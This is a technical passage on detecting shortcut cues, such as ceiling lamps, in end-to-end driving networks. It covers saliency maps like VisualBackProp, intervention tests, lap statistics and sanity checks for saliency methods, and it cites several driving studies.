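The roboracer study by Clement and colleagues is the closest modern experiment on an indoor track, and it includes VisualBackProp maps. The team built five tracks from plastic pipes and recorded about 100,000 frames, driving each track in both directions. They scaled the full camera image down to 120 × 212 pixels without cropping the upper part. The camera's vertical field of view is 42 degrees, so if it was mounted level, the image reached 21 degrees above the horizontal, high enough to include distant ceiling lamps.

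The varied layouts make a lamp shortcut less likely. If the tracks were in the same hall, the same lamp would have appeared during a left turn on one track and during a right turn or a straight section on another. Clement and colleagues chose a depth camera partly because they expected it to cope better with changes in light, but they did not vary the lighting, so their experiments don't test this.

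None of the colour-only networks completed five laps, but each way of adding depth produced at least one network that did. To understand why one colour-only network crashed, the team compared maps for a frame just before it went off the track. The crashed network's map was evenly bright across the area in front of the car, with no emphasis on the bend. Three of the successful networks responded more to the right side of the road, and the fourth responded more to distant parts of it. The team suggested that the missing emphasis on the bend contributed to the crash.

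One frame can't establish that. A car about to crash may already be badly placed, and the other networks might never have reached the same position. Depth is also hard to read from the map, because the most robust network received it as a fourth plane beside the three colour planes, and its first layer mixed all four. VisualBackProp averages the resulting feature maps, so a bright spot could come from a colour edge, a depth edge or both.

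The team then added random noise to the input of the four successful networks. Only the network with depth as a fourth plane kept driving. To measure how far the noise distorted its maps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares matching small patches of two images and multiplies two factors for each pair. Without two small constants that prevent division by zero, the product is

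$$\frac{2\,m_1m_2}{m_1^2+m_2^2}\cdot\frac{2\,k}{v_1+v_2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average values of the two patches, *v*₁ and *v*₂ their variances and *k* their covariance. The first factor falls when one patch is brighter overall, and the second falls when their patterns differ. Identical images score 1. The surviving network's maps scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.67 at three increasing levels of noise, and the car stayed on the track at all three.

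Maps can be stable even when the network relies on a shortcut. A network that steered by the lamps and highlighted them in every frame, noisy or clean, would score close to 1. Random noise changes each pixel separately, while switching off a lamp changes a whole region at once, so a network could withstand the noise and still fail when the lamp goes off.

### Comparing network designs

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) used saliency maps to compare network designs rather than to look for spurious cues. They built a controller inspired by the nervous system of a small worm. Its 19 control neurons have 253 connections and receive 32 features from convolutional layers. They tested it on a full-size car against a conventional convolutional network and two other recurrent networks (networks with a memory of earlier frames), with up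 to three levels of noise added to the camera images. One of the recurrent networks, an LSTM, had the lowest error on recorded data but did not drive properly under the noise.

In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani reported that the new networks concentrate on the curbside and the horizon, and called this highly desirable. It probably is on a road, because the road's direction is clearest at the horizon. In a hall, the same band of the image may contain the far wall, the spectators and the most distant lamps, so an engineer who labeled it "horizon" could approve a shortcut without noticing.

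Later studies in this line used VisualBackProp with SSIM. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) compared clean and noisy maps from the convolutional layers of several designs. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) made the same comparison in a simulator built from real road images, with 1,600 pairs of maps for summer and 1,600 for winter. The designs with the most adaptable neurons had the most stable maps.

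The maps come from the convolutional layers, so they can't show what the recurrent part does with the features. Farsang and Grosu therefore also measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the network's steering along a one-kilometre drive. For their best design, the average absolute correlation was 0.65 in summer and 0.77 in winter. On a closed indoor track, this measure would have the same weakness as open-loop error. If a lamp always appears before the same bend, a neuron that responds to the lamp will also follow the steering.

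### Saliency maps as an alarm

Chen and colleagues used VisualBackProp to detect scenes that a driving network had not been trained for. They computed maps for the training images and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compressed each map of 60 × 160 pixels to 16 numbers. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns better than unfamiliar ones, so a low structural similarity (SSIM) between a map and its reconstruction signals a new kind of scene.

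The team trained an autoencoder on maps from Udacity's road recordings. New frames from the same recordings had an average SSIM of about 0.7. Frames from the team's indoor racing track scored almost zero, and the method classified all 500 of them as novel. The method worked better with the maps than with the camera images, which contain many details that don't affect steering.

Telling a public road from an indoor track is an easy test, though. A more useful test for an indoor car is to change the lighting in the same hall. If the network's maps usually highlight the lamps, switching the lamps off should change the maps and set off the alarm. While the lamps are on, the highlights count as normal and the alarm stays silent. The alarm can therefore warn of a change that breaks a shortcut, but it can't identify the shortcut beforehand.

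It could also miss a change in brightness. Chen and colleagues altered one picture in two ways that produced nearly the same squared error. Adding noise reduced the SSIM to 0.64, but brightening reduced it only to 0.98. They considered this appropriate because convolutional networks tend to tolerate brightness changes better than noise. However, Camara's cars crashed when the room became brighter, which is a reason for caution. If brighter light raises activations across the whole image, the pattern on the map may hardly change even as the steering goes wrong.

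### What road studies found in a few frames

In studies of full-size cars, VisualBackProp maps have mostly highlighted sensible features. Bojarski and colleagues found that their network responded to lane markings and ignored lines painted across the road. When the left marking disappeared between two frames, the highlight moved to the right marking. In shadow, the network picked up the markings only where they were visible. In one example, however, the map highlighted other cars instead of lane markings. Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network that processed short video clips, and suspected that it steered partly by the car in front. A car ahead usually follows the lane, so its position correlates with the correct steering until it turns off.

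In *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018), Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues trained a network close to PilotNet on more than 200 hours of driving around Paris. Their sample maps highlighted road markings, road borders and traffic cones. A wider view with less of the surroundings cropped out led to about 80% more recoveries, when the simulated car strayed too far and had to be put back. They suggested that giving the network only the useful parts of the image is better, although a wider view may also leave fewer pixels for the road.

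In *Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions*, Maanpää, Taher and colleagues (2020) trained networks on driving on Finnish roads, about half of it in winter. They published maps on a logarithmic scale for one frame from each of four test recordings. Lane lines stood out, especially the right-hand one. The researchers cautioned that other high-contrast features can also light up, even if they are unrelated to the curve of the road, and pointed to a partial example in their own maps.

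Maps like these would probably have exposed a shortcut as pervasive as the Donkey Car's, where the highlights missed the lane lines in nearly every frame. They could miss a shortcut confined to certain places or conditions. If a cue is highlighted in a tenth of the drive's frames, four frames picked at random would include none of them about two times in three. Frames chosen to illustrate a paper are not random either, and an author may prefer the clearest ones.

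The Finnish study published maps for a network that combined camera images with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. This network had the lowest error on the recorded test drives, but on a narrow, winding road it needed 20 interventions in 9.5 kilometres, compared with 14 for a network that used lidar alone. The team attributed much of the trouble to low sun, which overexposed the wet road in the camera image. The published maps came from the earlier recordings, so they could not show what the network responded to when it failed on this road.

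A network trained on thousands of kilometres of different roads is unlikely to use a lasting landmark as a cue. This is more plausible for the version that Toromanoff and colleagues fine-tuned for a single test track, using 90% of its images from that track. They had covered the lane lines in the two sharp bends, so the network had to steer by something else there. Because this version was more sensitive to light than the original, the team recorded sessions about an hour apart from sunrise until after dark. It then drove more than 50 laps without human help. The sample map for this network highlights the cones, which are an intended cue. Maps sampled from every part of the lap could help show whether it also relied on fixed objects beside the two bends.

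## Testing whether a highlighted cue steers the car

A map that highlights a lamp gives the engineer a hypothesis: the network steers partly by this lamp. A VisualBackProp map can't confirm it, because the method leaves out the steering head. An intervention test changes the lamp, in the image or in the room, keeps everything else the same and measures the change in steering. If *x* is the original image and *x*′ is the edited one, the effect of the edit is

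$$\Delta = F(x') - F(x)$$

With dropout turned off, a network always gives the same output for the same image, so any difference in output between a stored frame and its edited copy comes from the edit. The result is still uncertain because the frames may not represent the whole drive, and the edit may have changed more than the lamp.

PilotNet's only input is the image, so keeping everything else the same is easy. Other networks also receive the car's speed, a route instruction or earlier frames. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) edited traffic lights and stop signs in a single-camera driving model's images and kept the past motion and route instruction the same for both versions of each scene. If a network processes several frames at once, the engineer has to paint the lamp out of every frame.

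Editing stored images takes minutes and can't damage the car, so it comes first. Changing the real room takes longer but avoids the problems of artificial images.

### Painting out the lamp

The simplest edit replaces the lamp's pixels with the colour of the ceiling around it. This edit is best made on the full camera image, before cropping and resizing, so that the edited frame is processed like any other. The lamp's reflection on the floor is a separate cue, so painting out the lamp alone, the reflection alone and then both will show which of them affects the steering.

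The edit itself can also change the steering, because it may leave a sharp edge or an oddly smooth patch that the training images did not contain. To measure this effect, the engineer makes the same kind of edit to a control patch, a part of the image that should not affect the steering. The control patch should match the lamp's size and shape. It should also sit at a similar height, because pixels in the image's outer rows have fewer paths through PilotNet to the output.

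The control edit should also change the pixel values by about as much as the lamp edit does. Painting ceiling colour over bare ceiling changes almost nothing, so any lamp would look important by comparison. Painting over a white notice on the far wall is a better control. The notice could itself be a landmark, so it is safer to use several control patches and treat any that has a large effect as another possible shortcut.

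### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an engineer takes five frames of the same right-hand bend from five different laps. The lamp, a stretch of lane line and the control patch each cover 4% of the image. All the numbers in this table are invented, and they give the steering angle in degrees to the right:

| Frame | Original | Lamp painted out | Lane painted out | Control painted out |
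|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Average size of change | | 5.6 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The averages ignore the sign of each change, so opposite changes can't cancel. Subtracting the control's effect leaves 5.2 degrees for the lamp and 3.3 for the lane. The network uses both cues, and in this bend it relies more on the lamp.

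The lamp edit had a larger effect than the control edit in all five frames. If the two edits were equally likely to have the larger effect in each frame, the chance of this result would be 1 in 32. But in frame 4, painting out the lamp changed the steering by only one degree. The engineer should look at that frame, since a second lamp may have been in view.

Without the lamp, the average steering command falls by 5.6 degrees, from 11.6 to 6.0. The car has 26 centimetres between its axles, so a steering angle δ gives a turning radius of about 0.26/tan δ metres, and the radius grows from 1.3 to 2.5 metres. If nothing corrected the car, after one metre it would be about 19 centimetres outside its usual path, which could be enough to leave the lane on a narrow indoor track.

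### Masking highlighted regions one by one

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Kim and Canny applied this kind of test to every highlighted region in a large set of road recordings. They combined PilotNet's convolutional design with an attention layer and an LSTM. The attention layer weighted each cell of a 10 × 20 grid, which they enlarged to match the 80 × 160-pixel image.

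Their program divided the map into regions by scattering 500 random points over it, with more points where the attention was stronger. It grouped points that lay close together and drew an outline around each group. It then set the pixels inside one outline to zero, ran the network again and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. The program kept a region on the final map only if masking it had an effect.

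In recordings from the driving-software company Comma.ai, 62% of the highlighted regions had no effect on steering, compared with 58% in about an hour of highway driving from a research centre at Berkeley. Kim and Canny call these regions spurious because the network did not use them to steer, whereas a spurious cue is one that the network wrongly relies on. They argue that attention has to cover anything that might matter. For example, the network attends to foliage where road signs often stand, and only the later layers establish that no sign is there.

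They also checked whether adding attention made the steering less accurate. The table gives the average error on test recordings in degrees, with a range for three settings of the attention layer:

| Recordings | Without attention, fully connected head | Without attention, LSTM | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44–2.56 |
| Berkeley | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18–1.25 |
| Udacity | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15–4.19 |

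Attention made little difference to accuracy. The table doesn't measure the effect of removing regions from the map, which couldn't change accuracy because it only alters what the viewer sees.

The 62% and 58% figures apply to attention maps, so the share for VisualBackProp could be higher or lower. Both figures also depend on how large a change counts as an effect. Masking one region at a time can also miss redundant cues, as occlusion does. Kim and Canny measured lost accuracy rather than the change in steering, which suits their purpose but could hide a shortcut. If masking a lamp moved the command from two degrees too far left to two degrees too far right, the size of the error would stay the same even though masking had changed the steering by four degrees.

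### Artefacts in edited images

Kim and Canny filled each region with black but did not compare the results with those from black control masks of the same size. Some regions may therefore have seemed to matter because of the black patch itself rather than what it covered.

A control can't detect every artefact, because some occur only where the real cue was. If the engineer paints out a lamp but leaves its glow on the ceiling, the network may still locate the lamp by the glow. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, when they removed objects from road images to test large driving models that describe their reasoning in words. They discarded edits that left a trace of the object, such as the red glare of a removed vehicle's tail light.

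Before an editing program was chosen, five people rated the results of three programs from 1 to 5 on overall realism, removal of the object, removal of its shadows and reflections, and preservation of everything else. The best program averaged 4.61, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The top-rated program can edit pixels outside the object's outline, so it can remove reflections. But an image that looks natural to a person may still contain traces that a network detects, so high ratings don't replace a control experiment.

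Another safeguard is to repeat the test with three fills: plain ceiling colour, a copy of nearby ceiling, and pixels from a photograph taken at the same spot with the lamp off. If all three change the steering by a similar amount, the fill probably isn't causing the change.

When Manalu and colleagues changed the models' written reasoning, they also made control edits that reworded it without changing its meaning. They measured how far a change of meaning moved the planned path, subtracted the movement caused by rewording alone, and compared the effect with that of blanking out the cameras. For one model, Alpamayo-1.5, reversing the stated decision moved the path only 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. The engineer of a small car can also express the lamp's effect as a fraction of the effect of a blank image, though a blank image is highly unnatural.

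A control that changes more of the image than the test edit can make the evidence stronger. In *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared edits that should change a driving decision, such as inserting a pedestrian, with changes in weather and lighting that should not. Their model condenses each frame into 16 short lists of numbers, which changed strongly after the first kind of edit and comparatively little after the second. Rain or darkness alters far more pixels than one pedestrian, so the number of pixels changed can't by itself explain the difference. This comparison measures changes in the model's summary of the scene, but a test for a shortcut also has to measure changes in steering.

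### Moving the lamp, and NVIDIA's shift test

An engineer can also move a lamp sideways in the image, rather than remove it, and fill the gap with ceiling. This keeps the overall brightness and the number of lamps the same. If the network steers by the lamp's position, the steering command should change steadily as the lamp moves from, say, 20 pixels left to 20 pixels right of its original place. An editing artefact is unlikely to produce this pattern, because the seams are much the same however far the lamp moves.

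Bojarski and colleagues ran a test of this kind on PilotNet in 2017. Their maps had highlighted lane markings, parked cars on a street without markings, and the grass along the edge of another road. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the team believed the training data contained no such vehicle. These objects looked like sensible things to steer by, and the team ran the test to find out whether they controlled the steering.

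The team first selected every pixel whose VisualBackProp score was above a threshold and widened the selection by 30 pixels, an amount they chose by experiment. They then made three series of test images by shifting only the selected regions, only the background, or the whole image to the left or right. For each shift distance, they calculated the median change in the steering output 1/*r* across 200 images.

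Moving the selected regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance moved, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving the background had a much smaller effect. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that their method finds the regions that matter most for steering. The results are good evidence that the selected regions together controlled most of the steering in a typical frame.

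The experiment is weaker evidence about the highlighted objects themselves. On PilotNet's usual input of 66 × 200 pixels, widening a single pixel by 30 pixels in every direction gives a square that covers 28% of the image. A few highlights in different places could select most of the frame, including plain road and other things the map had not highlighted. The team did not compare the selected regions with randomly placed regions of the same size, so they cannot rule out that part of the effect comes from moving a large area.

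The test also can't show which of several highlighted cues the network steers by. Suppose the map for a network that drives indoors highlights both the lamps and the lane lines. The test moves them together, so a network that steers entirely by the lamps would pass, as would one that steers by the lane. To find the shortcut, the engineer has to move each cue separately.

A network that relied on a background object in 40 of the 200 images could also have the same median change as one that never did. Plotting the change for every image, grouped by part of the track, would reveal such cases.

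### Swapping backgrounds

To test everything beyond the track at once, an engineer can combine the floor of one frame with the background of another. Take frame A from a left-hand bend and frame B from a right-hand bend. If *F*(A, B) is the command for the track of A with the background of B, the background's share of the steering is

$$s=\frac{F(\mathrm{A},\mathrm{B})-F(\mathrm{A},\mathrm{A})}{F(\mathrm{B},\mathrm{B})-F(\mathrm{A},\mathrm{A})}$$

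A share of 0 means the network followed the track, and 1 means it followed the background. For example, if the original image of the track gives −10 degrees, the original image of the background gives +10, and the combined image gives −4, the share is 0.3. As a control, the engineer can insert a background from the same bend on another lap. This leaves a similar seam but keeps the usual pairing of track and background, so the command should stay near −10.

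The effect of one cue can depend on another. Gagvani and colleagues combined each of 9,000 images with three route instructions and two records of past motion, and measured what made their model's internal features vary. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for a further 18.5%, so more than half of the image's influence depended on those inputs. A lamp may likewise matter little when the lane is clearly visible and a great deal when glare hides the lane. Repeating the lamp edit on images with the lane painted out would help test this.

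### Changing the real room

Switching off a real lamp avoids artificial images and is closer to what will happen in use. But it darkens the floor, removes the reflection and may make the camera lengthen its exposure, so the test can't show which of these changes affected the steering.

The first version of the test can use a parked car. The engineer places it at about 20 points around the track, photographs the view from each with the lamp on and off, and compares the network's commands. To separate the lamp's appearance from its light, the engineer can hang a card that hides the lamp from the camera but lets its light reach the floor. The same card hung beside the lamp serves as a control. If hiding the lamp changes the steering and the control card does not, the network is probably using the lamp as a landmark. If only switching the lamp off has an effect, the floor's brightness or the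 reflection is more likely the cue.

The next step is to drive laps with the lamps on and laps with them off, preferably alternating between the two. If all the laps with the lamps on came first, a weakening battery or a setting sun could cause a difference that looks like an effect of the lamps.

Driving the track in reverse keeps the lane lines but changes the views of the ceiling and turns every left-hand bend into a right-hand one. If the car still drives well, it is unlikely to rely heavily on particular lamps. A crash is harder to interpret, because the network's training may have included few right turns. A figure-of-eight track has turns in both directions whichever way the car drives, so a crash there would be more informative.

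Moving a portable track to another room changes the lamps, walls and furniture all at once. If the car still follows the track there, that is the best evidence that the network steers by the track. If it fails, the engineer has to return to the smaller tests to find the cause.

### Seven networks under changed light

Teti, Hahn and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough indoor experiment of this kind, reported in *A controlled investigation of behaviorally-cloned deep neural network behaviors*. They built an L-shaped track of 3.56 × 2.34 metres with foam walls and used a Brookstone Rover, a small remote-controlled tracked vehicle with a camera. The Rover sent its images by Wi-Fi to a computer, which ran the network and returned a command to pivot left, pivot right, go forward or go backward.

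Several people drove the vehicle round the track in one direction to collect about 250,000 frames. The team used them to train seven networks:

- a fully connected network without convolutions
- a small network with two convolutional layers
- four larger convolutional networks designed for classifying photographs: AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception-V3 and ResNet-26
- an LSTM that processed each image row by row.

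They trained each design separately on single greyscale frames, single colour frames and stacks of three greyscale frames from different moments.

In the first round of tests, each trained network attempted 40 laps of the same track, ten from each of four starting points. Half the laps took place with all the room's lights on and half with only a third on. According to the 2021 article, all the training data came from an intermediate light level. AlexNet completed all 40 laps with colour frames, and most of the other large networks completed about 95% of theirs with at least one type of input. ResNet-26 did less well, and the fully connected network did far worse than the rest.

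An earlier paper by the same team, *A Systematic Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Teti, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), contradicts the article on the training light. It says that half of the training data was recorded with all the lights on and half with a third of them on. If that is correct, the networks had already trained under both test conditions, and the laps are a weak test of how they drive in unfamiliar light. The success rates also combine the two light levels, so two failures in 40 laps could both have happened in dim light.

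Even if the 2021 description is right, preprocessing helped the networks. The team rescaled each image by its own average and spread before passing it to the network, which would completely cancel a 30% increase in the brightness of every pixel. Camara's cars crashed when the room became brighter, so such robustness isn't automatic, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to rescaling alone.

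The results also can't rule out a shortcut based on the ceiling lamps. The team cropped out the top 110 of the 240 image rows, which would normally remove the ceiling from a forward-facing view, but the networks could still have used reflections or the pattern of light on the floor. A network that receives the whole image might have failed the same test.

### A new room, a new track shape and new objects

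For the second round, Teti and colleagues rearranged the room, changed the track to an oval, placed up to four unfamiliar objects on it and used another vehicle of the same model. They again ran half the laps in bright light and half in dim light. Each design drove with the input type that had worked best for it in the first round.

Success rates fell sharply. The 95% intervals below, calculated from the lap counts, give a range of underlying success rates that would be consistent with each result:

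| Network | Laps completed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40–69% |
| VGG-16 | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31–60% |
| ResNet-26 | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14–40% |

For a measured rate *p* over *n* laps, the Wilson formula gives the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

AlexNet and VGG-16 differ by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to 32, so the test can't establish which network is better. AlexNet's lead of 30 points over ResNet-26 has an interval of about 10 to 50, which makes a real difference likely. These calculations treat the laps as independent and apply only to the trained networks that were tested. Training the same design again with another random seed could give a different result, as Codevilla and colleagues found.

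Small differences take many laps to confirm. An engineer would need about 390 laps per network to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 55% and 45%. Detecting a rise in crashes from 5% to 25% when the lamps go off would take about 46 laps in each condition. A continuous measure can reveal smaller effects in fewer laps. Teti and colleagues filmed the first round from the ceiling and calculated how much the vehicle's distance from the centre of the track varied within each second. Inception-V3 swerved much more than AlexNet, even though it completed most of its laps.

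The room, the track, the objects and the vehicle all changed together in the second round. Any of these changes could have caused the drop, so it does not show that the networks had relied on the background. Changing only the room first, then only the track, would have separated these causes.

### Validation loss and completed laps

The team also compared lap completion with validation loss, which measures open-loop error on about 7,000 frames from a separate drive. Inception-V3 and VGG-16 had the same loss on stacked frames, but in the first round Inception-V3 completed 50% of its laps and VGG-16 completed 95%. AlexNet had one of the worst losses with colour frames but completed every lap.

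In the 2018 account, differences in loss explained 46% of the variation in success in the first round and 34% in the second, though the second figure comes from at most seven networks. Loss and success were therefore only loosely related. This may be partly because the human drivers took the bends differently, so similar validation frames sometimes had different correct answers.

### Flipping one pixel at a time

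To find out what each network responded to, Teti and colleagues changed every pixel in 50 images, one at a time. They set a pixel to 0 if its value was 128 or more and to 255 if it was lower, then ran the network again and recorded how much its outputs changed. The resulting heatmap shows the measured effect of changing each pixel. A cropped image has 41,600 pixels, so each heatmap needs that many forward passes, which would take about 39 minutes at the LSTM's speed of 18 colour images a second.

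| Network | Single-pixel changes that altered the chosen action |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.11% |
| VGG-16 | 2.11% |
| Inception-V3 | 1.07% |
| ResNet-26 | 0.64% |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 0.07% |
| LSTM | 0% |
| Fully connected | 0% |

The zeros don't mean that the last two networks ignored the image, since the LSTM completed many laps. A lamp or a wall covers hundreds of pixels, and a network that sums over the whole area will barely respond to a change in one pixel. If 400 pixels contribute equally to a sum, removing one lowers it by only 0.25%. An engineer who suspects that a lamp affects the steering should therefore alter the whole lamp in the image.

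The method also changes some pixels more than others. A white pixel goes from 255 to 0, while a mid-grey pixel goes only from 128 to 0. White lamps and black tape could therefore stand out more than a grey floor even if the network is equally sensitive to all three. Dividing each result by the size of the change would reduce this bias.

The heatmaps of AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-V3 mostly highlighted the ground ahead and the edge where the floor meets the wall. The small convolutional network's heatmaps also highlighted objects beyond the track and the room's rubber baseboard. This network did much worse in the second round, as one would expect if it had relied on the old room.

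ResNet-26's heatmaps often highlighted the pink colour of the track walls at the bends. The pink sections marked where to turn on the training track, so a network could use their colour as a shortcut and fail on a track with different walls. ResNet-26's poor second round fits that explanation, but the team also suggests that it struggled because it averages each of its last feature maps into a single number, which discards where things are in the image. Recolouring the pink sections in stored images, and an equal-sized stretch of straight wall as a control, would help to decide between the two explanations. If the network had learned to turn at pink, it should stop turning when the pink is removed from a bend and start turning when pink is added to a straight.

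## What saliency maps miss and what they show wrongly

VisualBackProp leaves out the steering head, so nearly half of PilotNet's parameters have no direct effect on the map. Filling the head with random weights would not change the map of any stored frame, although the car would probably leave the track within seconds.

### A lamp that looks four times as important as the lane

Suppose the last convolutional layer has 64 feature maps, also called channels. A lane line drives one channel to an activation of 10, and a lamp drives 40 other channels to an activation of 1 each. VisualBackProp averages over all 64 channels:

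$$\text{lane: }\frac{10}{64}=0.156\qquad\qquad \text{lamp: }\frac{40\times 1}{64}=0.625$$

The lamp looks four times as important as the lane in this layer, but if the head uses only the lane channel, the lamp has no effect on the steering. Averaging the channels would be right if the head gave every channel the same positive weight, but PilotNet's head has a separate weight for every channel and position, and the weights can be negative.

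The opposite error, in which the map hides a feature that strongly affects steering, is worse for an engineer looking for shortcuts. Suppose the lamp drives one channel to 2, while the lane line drives 40 channels to 1. The lamp averages 0.031 across all channels, a twentieth of the lane's 0.625, and hardly shows on the map. But if the lamp channel has a weight of 1 in the head and each lane channel has a weight of 0.01, the lamp contributes 2 to the steering command and the lane only 0.4.

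| Case | Lamp on the map | Lane on the map | Lamp's contribution | Lane's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head reads only the lane channel, with a weight of 1 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0 | 10 |
| Head gives most weight to the lamp channel | 0.031 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.4 |

### How far training corrects this

Defenders of the method can reply that the head and the convolutional layers learn together. The steering error reaches the filters only through the head, so the filters should come to produce what the head needs. For a filter weight *w* that affects the activations *a*ᵢ, the chain rule gives

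$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}\cdot\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial w}$$

The middle factor is how sensitive the head's output is to each activation. Where it is large, training adjusts the filter to reduce the steering error. This is why lane markings gradually stood out in the maps that Bojarski and colleagues made during training, although the network received only images and steering angles.

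The same equation limits the reply, because if the head ignores a channel, the middle factor is zero and training does not change that filter. A filter that responded to bright spots before training will still respond to them afterwards, and its activations still count in the average. Some engineers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, but it works slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay rate of 0.0001, plain gradient descent would shrink an unused weight by only 1% in 100,000 steps.

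Channels can also cancel each other. If two channels respond equally to a lamp and the head weights them 1 and −1, the lamp has no net effect on the steering, but VisualBackProp adds both responses to the map. Highlights without effect may be common in trained networks. In Kim and Canny's masking test, they made up more than half of all highlights, even though the attention layer was trained together with the rest of the network.

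Bojarski and colleagues also argue that it makes little difference that VisualBackProp ignores the weights, because small filters leave few paths from a pixel to the last convolutional layer. PilotNet has small filters, but a pixel near the centre of its input can still have about a trillion paths. The channels alone allow 24 × 36 × 48 × 64 × 64, or about 170 million, combinations, and each combination can pass through several thousand sequences of positions. VisualBackProp also leaves out one weight per layer on each path. If each of the five weights can vary by a factor of two, their product can vary by a factor of 32.

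Their road images also include cases where the maps look sensible but the steering is inconsistent. In the pair of consecutive frames where the highlight moved from the left lane marking to the right one, both proper cues, the steering error changed from −2.65 to 3.21 degrees. The team also showed a sharp turn where the network responded to a poor visual cue and steered badly. They described this as a correlation between poor cues and large errors, but a few chosen frames are not enough to establish one.

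### Testing a saliency method with random weights

Researchers can test a saliency method by randomizing the trained network's weights and computing the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't help anyone debug the trained network, because it would have looked almost the same without the training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to several methods that explain image classifiers.

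Their first test replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output layer back to the image, and computes a new map after each step. A variant randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large network for classifying photographs, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They compared the maps using rank correlation, structural similarity (SSIM) and a measure of edge similarity.

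In the second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A method that depends on the relationship between images and labels should give a different map for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
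|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and broke into separate patches |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changed but still looked plausible |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the outline of the object remained | Signs changed, but the outline of the object remained |

Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map no matter how much of the network the team randomised. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness.

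The results for integrated gradients are more relevant to lamps. With several blocks of Inception v3 randomised, the map still showed the outline of a bird. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for the absolute scores but dropped to about zero for the signed scores. The outline survived because the method multiplies the gradient by the input.

Gradient times input can make a bright object stand out even in an untrained network, because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. For example, if random weights produce gradients of the same average size everywhere, a lamp with a brightness of 4 would get scores four times as large, on average, as a ceiling with a brightness of 1. The signs would be randomly mixed, so a two-colour display would look speckled, but a display of absolute values would show a clear bright lamp. Integrated gradients would also highlight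 the lamp if the baseline image were taken with the lamps off, because the two images differ most there. The engineer therefore needs to check the signs and compare the map with one from an untrained network.

### What the tests imply for VisualBackProp

VisualBackProp computes its map from the convolutional layers alone, so part of its result can be predicted from the algorithm. Randomising the four layers of PilotNet's head, counting the output, one by one leaves the map identical, with a rank correlation of exactly 1. The map can begin to change only when the randomisation reaches the fifth convolutional layer. By the reasoning of Adebayo and colleagues, the method is therefore unsuitable for any question about what the head has learned.

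It is also possible to work out roughly what an untrained network's map looks like. Suppose a first-layer filter has no bias, and its weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Over a patch of pixels **x**, the weighted sum is also normally distributed, with standard deviation σ‖**x**‖, where ‖**x**‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. ReLU removes the negative half, so the average over many such filters approaches

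$$\frac{\sigma\,\lVert\mathbf x\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The average of the first layer's feature maps is essentially a blurred picture of the room's brightness. Before the network has learned anything, a lamp four times as bright as the ceiling gets four times the score. Later layers do the same to the maps they receive, so an untrained network will tend to highlight lamps. If the normalisation layer sets mid-grey to zero, the network will also highlight black tape, because the tape's pixel values are far from zero.

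A highlighted lamp is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut by itself. The engineer can compare the trained network with a control network trained on random steering angles, which corresponds to the shuffled-label test, and with ten untrained copies that use different random seeds. If the lamps' region-share score is 8 in the trained network and averages 2 in the untrained copies, training has strengthened the response to the lamps, and an intervention test on them is worthwhile.

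### Objections to the randomisation tests

Later work questioned how much these tests prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that integrated gradients lost nearly all rank correlation as soon as the last layer of an Inception network was randomized. It also suggested that random weights may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case a low correlation may partly reflect the added noise. The result also depends on how the tester draws the random weights.

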